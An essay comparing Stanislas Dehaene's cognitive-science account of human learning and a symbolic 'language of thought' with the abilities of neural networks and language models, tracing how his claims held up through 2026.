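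Attention selects what the brain processes, and therefore what it can learn. In *Fondements cognitifs des apprentissages scolaires*, Dehaene cites Bruce McCandliss's finding that people who attend to the overall shape of a written word don't discover the alphabetic code, and use an unsuitable circuit in the right hemisphere. Language models have a mechanism also called attention, which calculates how much each earlier word should affect the processing of the current one, but it lacks the bottleneck of the conscious workspace. Babies follow a teacher's gaze, and treat what the teacher shows them as important and general.

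Active engagement and feedback are parts of the same process. In *Active engagement, curiosity and error correction*, Dehaene describes how the brain predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the error to adjust its model. A passive learner makes no predictions and so has no errors to learn from. If a rat has already learned to expect food after a light, it learns nothing about a sound that accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise.

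Brains and machines are most alike in learning from errors. A language model in training learns from its errors in predicting the next word. However, it usually doesn't choose what it reads, whereas a child looks for things to learn. In 2007, Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built a version of curiosity into a robot by having it choose whatever activity reduced its errors fastest. It explored one object until it stopped making progress, then moved on to the next. Curiosity is easy to damage. When an adult repeatedly demonstrates everything a toy can do, children explore the next toy less.

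Consolidation turns slow, conscious effort into something automatic. A beginning reader takes longer to read a word for each letter added, but a fluent one reads an eight-letter word as fast as a three-letter one. Sleep helps with consolidation. While a rat sleeps, neurons in its hippocampus, which stores the day's events, repeat the firing sequences of an earlier run through a maze, sometimes twenty times faster. Dehaene thinks this trains the cortex, which learns more slowly but extracts general rules. In a 2004 experiment by Jan Born's group, people who slept after working on mathematical problems were much more likely to discover a hidden shortcut than people who stayed awake.

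Some game-playing programs do something similar by storing past moves and training on them again in random order. But a released language model doesn't normally go through its conversations overnight and learn from them.

### How reading takes over part of the visual system

Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Yet people who learn to read all use much the same part of the left visual cortex. Dehaene explains this with neuronal recycling, the idea that the brain can learn a new skill only by reusing a circuit whose original function was similar enough and which is still flexible enough to change.

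Reading uses a brain circuit that recognises visual shapes. Its connections change so that letters can activate speech sounds and, later, whole words can activate their meanings directly. In *Fondements cognitifs de l'apprentissage de la lecture*, Dehaene describes learning to read as gaining access to the brain's language areas through vision.

If reading takes over an older circuit, the circuit's original function should decline slightly, and there are signs that it does. Dehaene (2014) reports in *Quelques avancées récentes en neurosciences cognitives à NeuroSpin* that in people who can't read, the future reading area responds to faces, and that this response falls as reading improves. The representation of faces shifts elsewhere. Readers also become slightly worse at treating mirror images as the same thing, a habit that helps people recognise a cup from either side but makes it harder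 to tell "b" from "d".

Engineers do something comparable when they train a network on one task and then on another, which takes far fewer examples than starting again, so reuse doesn't separate brains from machines. But the hypothesis helps explain why the child's starting point matters so much. A reading lesson can be short because the child already has a visual system and a spoken language.

### How well has "How We Learn" aged?

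The book's English subtitle is *Why Brains Learn Better Than Any Machine… for Now*, and "for Now" was a wise qualification. Dehaene was mostly writing about networks that learned one task from a large set of examples. He argued that they needed too much data, picked up superficial patterns instead of abstract ideas, couldn't learn from one another as people do, and couldn't use a skill outside the task in which they learned it.

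Separating two kinds of learning helps in judging these claims today. During training, a model's connection strengths change. They stay fixed when the model responds to a prompt, but it uses the instructions and examples there to do something new. This second kind of learning was barely evident when Dehaene wrote the French edition.

**Data.** Alex Warstadt and colleagues, in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). That is roughly 300,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a child also sees, touches and moves around, and has a brain prepared by evolution. Models can also learn from much less text. In Warstadt's competition, the best models trained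 on a child-sized amount beat some trained on trillions of words, at least on the competition's language tests.

In narrower domains the gap can disappear. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed about 38 days of play per game, while the human testers practiced for two hours. By 2021, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues passed the typical human score after two hours of play.

Models can learn from very little within a prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could use a made-up word sensibly in a sentence after being given its definition. This looks a lot like the toddler who needs only one example of a new word because it has learned from earlier words what words are like. But GPT-3 learned this from far more language than any toddler hears.

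The gap in **abstraction** has narrowed the most. In ARC-AGI-2, a test released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. At release, each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, while the leading models scored below 5%. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%. AI systems have also proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which is hard to explain by superficial pattern matching. Geometric shapes, one of Dehaene's favourite examples, need separate treatment because they test how a network processes images.

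**Learning from others.** Dehaene complained that a network's knowledge stays locked in its connections, while a person can put an idea into a sentence and tell it to somebody else. Language models can now do this too. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked out by its R1 model, to train smaller models, which became much better at reasoning. This resembles a teacher writing a textbook, but children need far fewer examples, partly because they think about why the teacher chose each one. In an experiment by Hyowon Gweon and colleagues that Dehaene discussed in 2013, infants of 13 to 18 months saw an adult take three squeaking blue balls from a box. Whether they expected a yellow ball to squeak too depended on whether the adult could have picked the blue ones by chance.

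**Combining skills.** Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that networks could learn a new command such as "dax" and still fail at "dax twice". In 2023 they trained a standard network on many small tasks like this, and it combined new words about as well as people did. A single language model can now plan, write, test and explain a piece of software, so the claim that networks can't use a skill outside its original task no longer holds.

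The clearest remaining advantage of brains is that they keep what they learn. A child who works out the word "dalmatian" from seeing three dogs will probably still know it next week, and won't forget "poodle" in the process. A model that learns a word within a prompt loses it when the conversation ends, unless the product saves a note and feeds it back in. Developers can train the model further, but this can damage old skills unless they mix in old training material. In Dehaene's terms, a model has a fast memory in its prompt and a slow one in its connections, but no process like sleep that routinely moves knowledge from one to the other.

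## Do deep networks represent the world as human brains do?

A person and a network can give the same answers and still represent the problem differently. Dehaene thinks deep networks resemble the brain in how they represent pictures and the meanings of words, but that people also have an internal code of symbols that networks lack. The evidence for the resemblance has grown since his 2019 course, and it is much less clear now than it seemed in 2021 that networks lack such a code.

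### How to compare a brain with a network

It isn't obvious how to compare a brain scan with numbers inside a computer, but researchers can compare the relations between representations in each. Dehaene explained this in his 2019 course, starting from an argument by the psychologist Roger Shepard. When you imagine a green square, there is no green square in your head, and no green neurons. But your brain's representation of a rectangle should be more like its representation of a square than its representation of a cauliflower.

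Representational similarity analysis compares two systems in three steps. Researchers first record each system's response to every item, such as the activity at thousands of points in the brain or the output of one layer of a network. They then calculate how dissimilar each pair of responses is, for example as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. If the responses to a square and a rectangle correlate at 0.9, their dissimilarity is 0.1, while the responses to a square and a cauliflower might correlate at 0.2, giving a dissimilarity of 0.8. These scores fill a table with a row and a column for every item. Finally, researchers compare the two systems' tables, which they can do even when one comes from a human brain and the other from a monkey, a network or people's judgements of similarity.

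In the next lecture, Dehaene turned to convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image and combine the results over many layers. Researchers had begun to compare them with the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps us recognise objects. According to *The Tale of Two Intelligence Fields* (Chorghay, 2022), Dehaene said at a debate in Paris in July 2022 that AI models successfully reproduce the early stages of vision and some aspects of language processing.

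One of his later examples shows a close but incomplete match. Dehaene (2023), in *La représentation vectorielle des mots et des concepts*, described a theory by Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky of how a system could learn a new visual category from a few pictures. The system averages its responses to the examples, then assigns each new picture to the category with the nearest average. The theory applies to a trained network and to a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, and in both, a sample of about 200 units or neurons works nearly as well as all of them. However, the responses varied along about 35 dimensions in the network and only 12 in the monkey.

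Similar tables show only that two systems group the chosen items similarly. The systems might still compute the groups differently or disagree about untested items. A comparison based on photographs of animals and furniture could easily miss a difference in how people and networks see a square.

### Words and sentences as vectors

The 2023 course was about the neural code. Its premise, given on an early slide of *Cellules grand-mère ou vecteurs neuronaux* (Dehaene, 2023), is that one concept does not correspond to one neuron. If a concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, we can write it as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space with many dimensions.

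Computer scientists had arrived at vectors in a different way. The linguist John Rupert Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps". Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns a vector for each word by predicting which words appear near it. The program gets no definitions, but its vectors capture a surprising amount of meaning. Gabriel Grand and colleagues drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and found that the positions of other words along it predicted people's judgements of size.

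These vectors also predict brain activity. Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned seven people while they listened to more than two hours of stories, and worked out how activity at each point in the brain varied with the words' vectors. They could then partly predict the brain's response to a new ten-minute story. But when Jiaqing Tong and colleagues scanned people reading single nouns, ratings of the nouns on 65 aspects of experience, including sensation, movement and emotion, often predicted the activity better than word2vec did. This makes sense, since word2vec learns only from text.

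Sentences are harder. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so adding up the word vectors gives the same total for both. Dehaene (2023), in *La représentation vectorielle du langage*, discussed a solution from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, which ties each word to its role before adding:

subject ⊗ John + verb ⊗ loves + object ⊗ Mary

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. John as subject and John as object then have different vectors, and the two sentences have different totals.

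Monkeys do something similar with sequences. In 2022 Liping Wang, Dehaene and colleagues reported recordings from 5,325 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that were remembering sequences of up to three locations on a screen. The neurons represented the first, second and third locations along nearly independent dimensions. The memory of locations 5, 3, 1 was therefore roughly the sum of "5 in first place", "3 in second place" and "1 in third place". Dehaene asked whether the brain could store a sentence in the same way, with slots for subject and object instead of first and second. Sentences such as "John, who is a rich banker, loves Mary" pose a problem because one clause sits inside another. He acknowledged on a slide that nobody really knows how neurons encode nested structures.

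He also showed that the AI of the time had trouble with structure. The image generator DALL-E 2 could draw Darth Vader in nineteenth-century dress, but had difficulty drawing a green triangle to the left of a blue circle, which required matching each colour to the right shape. ChatGPT answered that one half was larger than two fourths, then that they were equal, and then, when he asked if it was sure, that one half was larger after all. These examples illustrate the problem well, but they are weak evidence about networks in general because they show only what two products got wrong by early 2023.

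Dehaene's own laboratory found more resemblance between brains and language models. Théo Desbordes, Dehaene and colleagues expected a brain to need more dimensions to combine words into a meaning than to read nonsense in the style of "Jabberwocky". They found this pattern in recordings from 11 people and in language models.

### A language of thought

Dehaene based his main claim about what is special in people on comparisons with other animals. In the 2018 course, he distinguished five kinds of knowledge about a sequence: which item tends to follow which, which items form a group, which item comes first or second, abstract patterns such as "two the same, then a different one", and structures nested inside other structures. He argued that other animals can learn the first four, but that there was no evidence yet that they can learn nested structures. He had to qualify this because he and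 Wang had taught macaques to reproduce a sequence in mirror order, which requires a fairly powerful grammar. But the monkeys needed tens of thousands of attempts and still made mistakes, while preschool children found the rule in five attempts or fewer.

Dehaene's explanation is that people have a language of thought, an internal code that combines a small set of symbols into nested expressions, much as a computer program does. In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues proposed that people have several such languages, for domains such as mathematics, music and shape, and that these use different brain circuits from spoken language. In *Dissecting the Language of Thought Hypothesis across Marr's Levels*, Sablé-Meyer names two properties that thoughts share with programming languages, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to build endless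 new expressions from a few parts. Systematicity means, for example, that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

The laboratory tested the idea with a dot that visits the eight corners of an octagon. Number the corners 1 to 8 clockwise, and compare two sequences:

- **Regular:** 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8
- **Irregular:** 1, 4, 3, 8, 6, 2, 7, 5

The regular sequence traces two squares. You can store it as "start at 1, visit four corners two places apart, then do the same again from one place further on". That takes five numbers: the starting point, the four corners, the step of two, the two repetitions and the shift of one. The irregular sequence has no such pattern, so you have to remember all eight positions. The laboratory's actual measure, minimum description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence in the proposed language.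 The language has instructions for rotation, symmetry and repetition, and one repetition can contain another.

Description length predicted how well people remembered the sequences. They made errors on more than half of the irregular ones, but did much better when the dot traced squares, arcs or zigzags. After three to five positions of a regular sequence, they could often anticipate the rest. Preschool children and adults in the Amazon with little or no schooling could do this too.

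In 2019 Liping Wang and colleagues asked people in a scanner to follow the dot with their eyes. Dehaene reported in the yearbook that the shorter the description, the more often people looked at the next position before the dot got there. Description length also predicted activity in a large network of visual, parietal and prefrontal regions, which overlapped with the regions for mental arithmetic and higher mathematics. The classical language areas were inactive, or even less active than usual.

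Brain activity could increase with description length just because harder sequences take more effort, but two results make this less likely. Activity fell again for the most complex sequences, as expected if people could find no short program for them, although they might also have given up trying. In a later experiment with magnetic recordings, brain activity followed the predicted groups, with two groups of four for the two squares and four groups of two for a zigzag.

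Researchers who invent a language can also choose its instructions to fit their data. The best answer to this worry is that Dehaene and colleagues applied the same structure to sequences of two sounds, replacing the geometric moves with "stay" and "switch". The adapted language predicted people's memory for 16-sound sequences better than several standard measures of complexity.

### Squares, baboons and networks

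The main evidence that networks lack a language of thought comes from an experiment on people, baboons and convolutional networks that Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2021. The findings discussed so far do not show this.

Each screen showed six four-sided shapes. Five were the same shape at different sizes and angles, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The task was to find the odd one out, and guessing would be wrong five times in six. The team used 11 shapes, from squares to completely irregular quadrilaterals, and moved the corner by the same amount each time.

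People found the intruder much more easily among squares and rectangles than among irregular shapes. The effect also appeared in French preschoolers and in Himba adults in Namibia without formal education. The team trained 20 baboons on the task with flowers, patches of colour and other non-geometric images, then tested them on the quadrilaterals. The baboons improved with practice, but squares never became easier for them than irregular shapes.

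The team compared two models of the task. The symbolic model encodes each shape as a list of ones and zeros, which record properties such as whether it has right angles, parallel sides or equal sides, and compares the lists. The other model feeds the six images into a convolutional network and picks the image whose vector is furthest from the average of the others. The network predicted the baboons' errors well and educated adults' errors poorly, while the symbolic model did the opposite. A mixture of the two worked best for the preschoolers and the Himba adults.

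In the summary of his 2020 course, Dehaene concluded that baboons see a square approximately, much as a convolutional network does, while people see it as a combination of symbols. The experiment is very good evidence that people and baboons differ, because both did exactly the same task. It is weaker evidence about networks, because it tested only one family of them, and networks vary much more than baboons do.

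Declan Campbell and colleagues made that objection with two sets of results. In *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023), they designed a network to favour relations between items and trained it on suitable examples. It then did better with regular shapes, as people do, without being given any symbols. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) also reported more human-like behaviour in large vision models that lacked this special design.

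Dehaene could reply that these models learned from huge numbers of pictures, many showing buildings, screens and diagrams that people had made. They may have learned the human preference for right angles from these pictures. That would not explain where people got this preference, but it would still mean that a network can learn to treat squares as special without built-in symbols.

His laboratory partly conceded the point in later work. For *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (2025), Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues recorded brain activity while adults and six-year-olds looked at shapes. Convolutional networks matched the early visual activity in adults but not the later parietal and prefrontal activity. A list of geometric properties matched that later activity, but so did a more advanced vision model, a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The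 result supports the idea that people process shapes in two ways, but it doesn't show that a network can't do the same.

### What Dehaene has said as AI improved

In June 2021 Dehaene, Mallat and Rizzi held their symposium on language in brains and machines because, they wrote, computer scientists had mostly built language models in isolation from linguistics and neuroscience. They asked whether the three fields might one day share a "standard model" of language. Dehaene gave the final talk, *Why Humans Still Trump Machines* (2021), on the language of thought.

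In his research report for the same year, Dehaene argued that networks could not explain even the simplest human knowledge of geometry or music because they had no symbols they could combine recursively. He also wrote that language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not perform as well as a person. One of his examples was subject-verb agreement. In "The boss who rewards his employees want a raise", the nearby plural "employees" can cause a network to accept "want". Yair Lakretz and colleagues at the laboratory had found that people handled several nested clauses much better than networks did.

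Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind objected in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) that the comparison was unfair because the people, unlike the models, had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced. His reanalysis also suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. This is a strong reply, and the grammar experiments therefore no longer show a human advantage.

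By 2022 Dehaene and colleagues were more cautious. They noted "massive progress" in how networks handled language and mathematical expressions, but said the networks' performance was often brittle. They accepted that nobody knew how neurons could implement symbols. They still thought that any future model of the human mind would need symbols, a view they described as unpopular at the time.

Dehaene's position on the brain had changed little by 2025. The abstract of his June talk in Portugal, part of the University of Coimbra's *Mind and Brain Lectures*, states that existing network models can't account for even elementary human perception, and that the neural codes for symbols and syntax "remain to be discovered". In October he opened a Collège symposium on forms of intelligence, which Collège de France's *Formes de l'intelligence* (2025) describes as a response to the rise of AI. His lecture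 was listed in English as *How does the human brain compare with today's artificial intelligences?*, with the subtitle "Some challenges from the cognitive sciences". The Coimbra abstract is a better guide to his views that year than this subtitle.

On 13 February 2026, Dehaene wrote in a short note on a slide about Turing and unconscious processing that AI increasingly captures both fast and slow thinking. He added that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 that week. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 84.6%.

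The test is relevant because the rules behind ARC puzzles often involve symmetry or repetition, which the language of thought is meant to explain. But the score doesn't show how the model found the rules. A model can work through many possible rules before it answers, whereas a child watching a dot move around an octagon can guess the next position almost at once. Dehaene can therefore accept the score and still hold that people represent the rules differently.

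AI's results in mathematics since then make it much harder to argue that networks can't handle nested symbols. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported in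 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lean is the kind of code that Dehaene has in mind, with symbols, strict rules and nested expressions.

These proofs don't refute Dehaene's theory of the human brain. Wang's scans and the baboons' errors don't depend on what machines can do, and a network that writes symbols may not use anything like them internally. But in 2021 he also argued that networks fell short because they lacked symbols they could combine. Either that was wrong, or large networks have since learned something that serves the same purpose.

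Researchers could look inside language models to find out whether they represent mathematics as people do. People seem to do mathematics largely outside the brain's language areas, and some patients who have lost their grammar can still do algebra. A language model learns grammar and algebra in one network, but it might still develop separate circuits for them. Researchers could also give a large model the sequences of positions on an octagon from Dehaene's experiments and use representational similarity analysis to compare its responses with those of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. If the patterns of similarity matched, the model might have learned a code much like the one Dehaene proposes for people.
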